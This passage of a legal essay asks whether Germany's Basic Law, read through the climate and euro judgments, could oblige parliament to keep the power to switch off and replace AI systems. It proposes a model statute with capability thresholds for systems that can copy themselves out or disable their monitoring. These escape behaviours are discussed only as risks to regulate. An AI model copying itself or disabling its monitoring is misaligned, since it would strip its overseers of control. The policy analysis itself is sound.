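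The Basic Law also gives all Germans a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available (Art. 20(4)). Some complainants in the ESM case invoked it, but the judges replied in 2014 that nobody can claim this right in proceedings that themselves offer a remedy. The right is meant for a time when the courts can no longer help, and by then an automated police force might have made resistance hopeless.

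### Companies and foreign states

A company or a foreign government could also become so powerful that the Bundestag's laws hardly matter to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI, and expect such AI to speed up industrial growth as well as research. If two economies start out equally large, and better AI lets one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years. The smaller country can still regulate the larger one's companies, but those companies can threaten to leave its market, and the smaller country's hospitals may need them.

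The 30% figure is invented, and the lead may not last. Competitors copy each other's methods, the best open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones, and no single country makes everything needed to produce advanced chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to preserve this balance by spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and by keeping the best AI accessible to many parties. A German court could hardly order such a policy, though politicians could pursue it.

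In most versions of this scenario, the German state has failed to stop someone else from becoming powerful but has not transferred any powers itself. The 2016 judgment on the bond purchases appears helpful because the Federal Constitutional Court was willing to review inaction. If EU bodies manifestly exceed their powers in a structurally significant way, the government and the Bundestag must act, and voters can enforce this duty. The court also said that citizens may not be subject to a political power that they can neither escape nor influence through elections.

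But this duty exists because Germany gave the EU its powers by treaty and therefore remains responsible for how EU bodies use them. Germany has given no such powers to AI developers. However influential they are, they do not exercise public authority unless the state puts them in charge of a public task. A voter who fears them would have to rely on the state's duty to protect.

The case would be different if Germany agreed to the dependence. An ally might offer its best model for the German armed forces and power grid, on the condition that the ally alone decides about updates and may withdraw the model at any time. If the Bundestag approved such a treaty, Germans would be subject to whatever the ally's government later decided, much as they would be if they had guaranteed its debts without limit. This case comes closest of all the AI cases to what the euro judgments forbid. The claimant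 would not have to show that the ally intends harm.

### Courts can foreclose choices too

If the claimant won, judges would decide what future parliaments may do with AI. This is a more serious objection than it was in the climate case. After 2021 the Bundestag could still weaken its temperature goal if it had good reasons, and a two-thirds majority in both chambers could have amended Article 20a. A ruling based on the right to vote, however, would rest on the part of the constitution that Article 79(3) protects even from amendment. If the court held in 2027 that this core forbids AI in certain public offices, no majority in 2045 could overrule it, however safe and useful the systems had become. Germans would have to wait for the court to change its mind or adopt a new constitution.

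Judges could also create the dependence they wanted to prevent. If a court barred German authorities from using advanced AI for twenty years, their staff might not learn how to run it. A later parliament that wanted to use it would have to take whatever foreign suppliers offered.

The court has considered a similar objection to limits on public borrowing. In 2009 a two-thirds majority wrote strict limits, known as the debt brake, into the Basic Law. In the ESM judgment, the court explained that such a limit restricts parliament's freedom now to protect its freedom later. A heavily indebted state has to pay interest first, which leaves it less tax revenue to spend as it chooses. By this reasoning, limits on AI dependence would be democratic because they keep later choices open.

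Later events weaken the argument. By early 2025, several large parties thought the debt brake was keeping Germany from paying for its defence and repairing its infrastructure. They amended it that March in the outgoing Bundestag because they would have lacked the necessary two-thirds majority in the newly elected one. A limit meant to keep choices open had come to block choices that a large majority wanted, and it helped a great deal that parliament could amend it.

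The reply therefore works only for some limits. According to the 2012 judgment, Art. 79(3) preserves the structures and procedures that keep the democratic process open, not existing law. A rule that the Bundestag must be able to inspect, redirect and eventually replace an AI system fits that description. The necessary staff and spare systems cost money, and a few suppliers may refuse the terms, but each new majority can still use as much AI as it likes.

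The right to vote gives judges no reason to ban AI in the benefits office. Voters may want faster decisions and accept the risk of errors, and a later parliament can reverse that choice as long as it can still give the system instructions.

The Federal Constitutional Court left it primarily to parliament to decide how far to bind itself today so that more choices remain later, and said that judges may not substitute their own expertise for parliament's judgment. Claimants can expect a court to repeat this about AI, where judges have even less expertise than in public finance.

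### Limits in place of a budget

A claim based on the right to vote does not depend on a stock running down or on a constitutional duty that will force the state to restrict freedom later. The violation occurs when parliament gives up the power, even if the AI system then works perfectly for decades. In the 2016 judgment, the court quoted its 1956 ruling on the Communist Party, where the judges wrote that it is not enough for rulers to look after their subjects, however well they do it. That reasoning applies even to a regime that keeps everyone alive and healthy but never lets them decide anything.

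Missing figures also matter less under the right to vote. The climate complainants needed a budget that was at least roughly recognisable, whereas the judges in the ESM case objected to the lack of certainty about an upper limit. The €190 billion was a ceiling on what Germany could ever owe, and it did not shrink from year to year. A contract that sets no limit on how long an AI system will run, what it may decide or how the supplier may change it has a similar defect. A judge can find that defect by reading the contract, without estimating the annual risk of a catastrophe.

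The claimant would not have to wait for harm either. The European Central Bank had not bought any bonds under its plan when the Federal Constitutional Court decided the case in 2016. The judges heard the complaints anyway, partly because purchases could begin at very short notice and their consequences would be irreversible.

But the judges then rejected the complaints, and their reasoning would count against any case based on an uncertain risk. Large losses on the bonds might have forced Germany to put new capital into its central bank. The judges found it unclear whether this would ever happen and saw no threat to the budget for the time being, partly because the EU's highest court had meanwhile limited the purchases. The government and the Bundestag only had to watch the programme closely and obtain any information they lacked. Someone who argues that AI might one day leave parliament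 powerless could expect little more than a similar duty to monitor.

None of the four judgments stopped the measure the complainants challenged. A claimant is most likely to succeed against a statute, contract or treaty whose own terms remove a decision from parliament's control. Few ministries would knowingly sign such terms. Parliament is more likely to lose its choices because officials retire, skills disappear and nobody orders the tests that would show whether a system can still be replaced. The climate ruling's argument about preparation time still fits that kind of loss better, although it again raises the question of what will force the state to act.

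## Weighing present against future burdens and deciding what to order

Suppose a claimant persuades the judges that a German law makes public services depend on AI agents, that the constitution may one day force the state to switch the agents off, and that by then it will be too late to prepare. The judges would still have to decide whether the law burdens later freedom disproportionately, which is the test the Climate Change Act failed.

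### What the judges would weigh

The claimant would point to the closed hospitals, failed payments and searches of private computers that the emergency stop would bring. She would not have to prove that these burdens would be unbearable, because under paragraph 194 of the climate ruling, proportionality protects freedom even before "an absolute level of unreasonableness has been reached".

The government would point to what a stricter law would take from people today. Companies could invoke the freedom to practise an occupation (Art. 12), and people who publish using AI could invoke freedom of expression (Art. 5(1)). Scientists would have the strongest position. The Basic Law sets no express limits on freedom of research (Art. 5(3)), so parliament can restrict it only to protect another interest that the constitution protects, such as life.

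Delay could also cost lives. About a million people die in Germany each year. Suppose that AI research would eventually prevent 1% of these deaths, and that a strict law postponed this by a year. The law would then cost 10,000 lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone in Germany would cost about 84 million. On average, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than

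10,000 / 84,000,000 = 0.012%.

This apparently overwhelming case for delay depends entirely on an invented probability, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such probabilities is strongest here. Nobody can measure so small a change in risk, and a law that applied only in Germany might not achieve even that. The patients would lose their year whether or not the law reduced the risk.

Judges would also be reluctant to make this calculation. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, because the state may not sacrifice the passengers to save people on the ground. But a law that slows research doesn't target anyone, so parliament may consider statistical lives, as it does when it sets speed limits. A court would probably leave that judgment to parliament.

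Many of the patients will also live in the future. Someone who falls ill in 2040 may need a drug that researchers could have found in 2030. Later generations therefore have an interest in both caution and speed, and a judge cannot simply side with the young against the old.

### A dispute without a fixed end point

In the climate case, parliament and the complainants agreed that Germany had to become carbon-neutral and disagreed only about the pace. If Germany banned a coal plant in 2028 instead of 2034, the owner would lose six years of business, but the country would have more CO2 left to emit later.

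AI policy has no such end point. Engineers may learn to control very capable agents, and people could then use them almost everywhere. If they fail, the state might have to keep some systems out of use for good. If parliament bans a system in 2027 that proves safe in 2032, people go without it for five years, and the ban neither protects them from a real danger nor spares them a later ban. If parliament permits a system that proves uncontrollable, the mistake may be permanent.

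Sebastian Müller-Franken, a law professor in Marburg, doubts that even climate policy required prohibitions. In a chapter of *Das andere Klimabuch* (2025), edited by Benkens, Bojanowski and von Storch, he argues that the court overlooked ways to protect the climate without restricting freedom. He says people could use as much electricity as they liked if power stations captured their CO2 or ran on nuclear energy. He is very optimistic about new reactors, and the court did want clean alternatives to make restrictions milder. But he is right that the state should first look for measures that spare freedom.

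That principle matters even more for AI, where nobody knows whether prohibitions will ever be necessary. A claimant demanding a ban would have to explain why a milder measure would not work as well. An operator might often achieve as much by disconnecting an agent from the internet, limiting its permissions or keeping staff who can take over its work.

Such precautions are also easier to weigh. Suppose spare staff and systems for essential services cost €2 billion a year, or €20 billion over ten years, and a forced exit from AI without them would cost €300 billion. At a 1% annual risk of a forced exit, the expected loss over the decade is about €29 billion, so the precautions are worth their price. At a 0.5% annual risk, the expected loss is about €15 billion, which is less than the precautions cost, so they are not worth buying.

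The answer again depends on a probability that nobody knows. But spare staff and systems also help after an ordinary cyberattack, a power cut or a supplier's bankruptcy, all of which happen much more often than an AI emergency. Parliament could justify them without any forecast about AI escaping control, so a court could require them far more readily than it could require limits on research.

### An obligation to plan

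The German judges made the weighing easier by asking for little. They left the 2030 target alone and told parliament to plan for the following years, which placed almost no burden on people in 2021. Jahn contrasts this with the *Urgenda* case, in which the Dutch Supreme Court required the Netherlands to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, although the EU-wide target was 20%. The Dutch judges took their figure from an IPCC report. A court setting a similar limit on AI risk would have no comparable figure.

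The Federal Constitutional Court would not need such a figure to order parliament to make a plan. In the climate case, it did not even require yearly emission amounts, since parliament could have given people a planning horizon in another way (para. 251). It could similarly let parliament decide what a plan for AI should contain, provided the plan gives people timely and reasonably specific guidance.

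Timing would be a bigger problem than in 2021, when the court gave parliament 21 months to amend the climate law. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow almost sixtyfold in that period. The judges might need to set a shorter deadline or impose temporary rules themselves, as they did in 1993 after striking down parts of the abortion law. Temporary rules would protect people sooner, but they would put judges in charge of a technology they know little about.

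### A model statute

A statute that satisfied such an order could be short. The version below covers only how essential services use AI, because the EU's AI Act already regulates which models companies may sell. Parliament would still have to check whether other EU rules, such as those on banks, allow it. The dates are illustrative.

1. Stages. By 2028, public authorities, hospitals, banks and power companies report which vital tasks depend on AI and how long it would take to replace the systems. From 2030, they must be able to switch off any AI agent within a day without endangering lives. From 2033, they must be able to replace any AI supplier within two years. By 2031, the Bundestag decides by statute what will apply after 2035.
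2. Capability thresholds. If tests show that an AI system can copy itself to outside computers or disable its monitoring, or if they cannot rule this out, essential services may use it only on an isolated network and under independent supervision. The government may add tests by ordinance, following criteria in the statute. Only the Bundestag may remove a threshold.
3. Fallback. Essential services keep enough staff, records or spare systems to perform vital tasks for thirty days without the AI system, and they rehearse this every year. They may buy AI only from suppliers that let them inspect it, switch it off and replace it.
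4. Revision. Independent experts publish a report every year. The Bundestag reviews the whole statute every two years and gives public reasons for what it keeps or changes. Except in an emergency, new duties take effect no sooner than twelve months after parliament adopts them.

### How each part could backfire

The stages would let buyers and suppliers plan ahead, as the court wanted a reduction path to do. A hospital that buys software in 2028 would know what it must be able to do in 2030 and 2033, so it would ask for an off switch, and suppliers would have a reason to build one. The court's reasoning about clean technology in paragraph 250 suggests that Germany could influence even companies in California. The court said that the German market creates strong demand by itself and that other countries face similar challenges.

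Much smaller countries want the same right. At a summit in November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said her government should be able to cut off access to an AI lab's models in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Barbados could hardly enforce that condition alone, but suppliers would find it harder to refuse if Germany and other large buyers demanded it too.

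Dated stages would backfire if they prescribed a particular technology too early, a danger the court also saw in climate policy (para. 253). The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add a chapter on them after ChatGPT appeared. If the Bundestag had fixed detailed AI rules up to 2035 in 2021, it would have regulated the wrong systems. The model statute therefore sets dates by which services must be able to stop and replace AI, and lets each service decide how.

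A deadline can also speed up the adoption it is meant to slow. If the duties applied only to systems installed from 2030 onward, ministries might hurry to install agents in 2029. Oil producers have a similar incentive to pump faster if they expect stricter climate rules. The duties must therefore also cover systems already in use, which is expensive but removes the incentive to rush.

The capability thresholds are a way to deal with the missing end point. The Bundestag does not have to decide now how dangerous AI will become, because the stricter duties apply only if tests reveal a dangerous ability or cannot rule one out. If engineers solve the problem, the Bundestag can remove the thresholds, and people will have lost little.

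It is less clear who should set them. In the climate case, the court required parliament to settle the essentials by statute. It rejected the objection, based on its *Kalkar* decision about nuclear reactors, that statutes can be too slow to protect people in a fast-changing field. The court's reason, given in the ruling's last headnote, was that climate law had to create a framework in which clean alternatives could develop at all, rather than keep up to date with new knowledge.

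AI requires both a framework set by parliament and tests that the government keeps current, as nuclear authorities did with safety measures. The framework can include the purpose of the thresholds and the criteria for setting them, but an exact number would soon be out of date. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but developers keep finding ways to achieve the same results with less computing. EU lawmakers expected this and allowed the Commission to change the figure.

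Badly drafted thresholds could also stop useful research. Scientists need capable models to study how such models escape and how to contain them. A general ban above a certain capability would affect these scientists first, so the model statute restricts only use in essential services.

Fallback capacity most closely matches the court's argument that later restrictions hurt less if people have alternatives. Companies could complain about the cost but would probably fail. According to the Bundestag's research service, parliament has wide leeway in economic policy and where a law interferes with rights only mildly. The duty covers only vital tasks because a small rural hospital might have a stronger complaint if it had to keep a spare for every program it uses.

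The duty would be wasteful if it forced nurses to rehearse paper procedures for tasks that no hospital has ever done by hand. A second AI system can be a better substitute, but only if it uses a different underlying model. Otherwise the two might fail together, as systems from one family do in Lo and Zhao's model.

The ruling firmly supports regular revision. Paragraph 212 obliges parliament to keep adapting environmental law to the latest science. The judges cited *Kalkar* for this too, so the duty probably does not depend on Article 20a alone. Müller-Franken likewise thinks parliament must monitor whether its restrictions work and respond if they don't.

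But if parliament revises the rules too often, suppliers cannot plan, and they will not redesign a product for a duty that may soon disappear. Reviewing the rules every two years is a compromise, but two years is a long time in AI, so the government needs the power to add tests between reviews.

A court should not order parliament to pass this statute, or any other, in such detail. Müller-Franken complains that the climate judges set parliament a goal and also determined the means, because little except prohibitions would remain once the carbon budget is gone. He thinks the separation of powers should leave the means to parliament. Judges who prescribed a list of capability thresholds would deserve that criticism much more than the climate judges did.

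### Germany's 2% of emissions

The government's most obvious objection is that none of this will stop a laboratory in the United States or China. Germany could make a similar argument in the climate case, because it caused only about 2% of the world's CO2 emissions. The court answered that argument in several steps, in paragraphs 199 to 204.

Article 20a requires the state to protect the climate, and no state can do so alone. The article therefore obliges Germany to seek solutions with other countries, for example through negotiations and treaties, and to carry out what they agree. If they fail to agree, Germany must still act at home and keep looking for ways to make its efforts more effective through international cooperation.

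The court answered that because Germany depends on other countries, it must not give them reasons to undermine cooperation. The Paris Agreement lets each state choose its own measures but requires it to make them transparent, so that others can trust it to do its part. If a rich country ignores its targets, poorer ones will wonder why they should meet theirs. Germany's measures should also strengthen confidence that countries can protect the climate while preserving decent living conditions and freedom.

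Müller-Franken finds the starting point plausible, but asks whether this is a legal argument or merely a political or moral one. He also points out that if high energy prices drive a factory out of Germany, its emissions continue elsewhere, and may rise if the new factory is less efficient. He thinks a measure with this effect survives the proportionality test only because parliament has wide leeway in judging what will work.

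### When one developer may be enough

The practical problem is worse for AI because a developer can move a training run to a foreign data centre far more easily than a steel company can move a furnace. Germans can also still use the finished model over the internet.

Small, independent risks of an AI disaster add up almost like tonnes of CO2, so a country that removes one of them makes everybody a little safer. Suppose ten foreign developers and one German developer each create an independent 1% annual risk. The total annual risk is 10.5%, and it falls to 9.6% if the German developer stops. AI risk still differs from emissions in that a single reckless developer could cause a disaster however careful everyone else is.

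If there is another foreign developer whose systems have a 50% chance of escaping control, stopping the German developer lowers the total risk only from 55.2% to 54.8%. The same sacrifice still reduces the risk, but by half as much as before. The bigger problem is that the leading developers are all abroad, so Germany may have no comparable risk to remove. A German ban on training frontier models could then restrict research and business for almost no benefit, and might fail the proportionality test as unsuitable.

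The objection is much weaker against the model statute. If an agent built in California fails in a Hamburg hospital, the hospital's spare system works regardless of what other countries do. This is like building a dyke to adapt to climate change. Spare systems would not save anyone from the worst catastrophes, but they would reduce the harm from an emergency stop, which is the burden that a claim modelled on *Neubauer* depends on.

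Governments find it harder to trust each other on AI than on climate. They can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, but they cannot easily see what a laboratory is training. They also have more to fear from a broken promise, because a country that secretly continued training could gain a decisive military lead. A German example would help only if other countries could check it. Germany could publish its test results and near misses, and show that hospitals can use AI while keeping the ability to switch it off.

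### A duty to negotiate

Even if a German example would help, the constitution may not require Germany to set one. Jahn points out that the court based the duty to cooperate on Article 20a alone. German constitutional law also has a general principle of openness to international law, but judges mainly use it to interpret German law and avoid conflicts with existing treaties, and it does not oblige the state to create new ones. A claimant in an AI case therefore could not establish the same duty simply by substituting AI for the climate.

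She could instead rely on the state's narrower duty to protect life and health, which can also require it to seek international solutions (para. 149). That duty should cover AI systems that might kill people, but not a peaceful loss of political choice.

Jahn also reads the ruling as implying that climate measures may restrict freedom only if they rest on an international agreement, because they would otherwise be unsuitable. This reading seems too strict, since paragraph 201 requires national action even without an agreement, but it is a sensible guide for limits on AI research. Germany could introduce fallback duties on its own, but a ban on training certain models would make much more sense as part of a treaty that binds the countries where developers train them.

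On 23 November 2026, at the summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such methods would directly address the problem of trust.

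The call is not binding, and there are reasons to doubt the deadline. The UN's news service, in a report carried by allAfrica, described it more cautiously as a call to "begin discussions", and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The United States has so far preferred a different approach, and in September President Trump convened technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026)).

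A German court could not find a violation merely because the government ignored the Secretary-General's call. If the government refused even to take part in talks about a danger to life, a claimant could cite that refusal as evidence that the state was neglecting its duty to protect. The call would matter far more if governments agreed on limits and the Bundestag approved them, because a court could then hold parliament to those limits as it did to the Paris goal.
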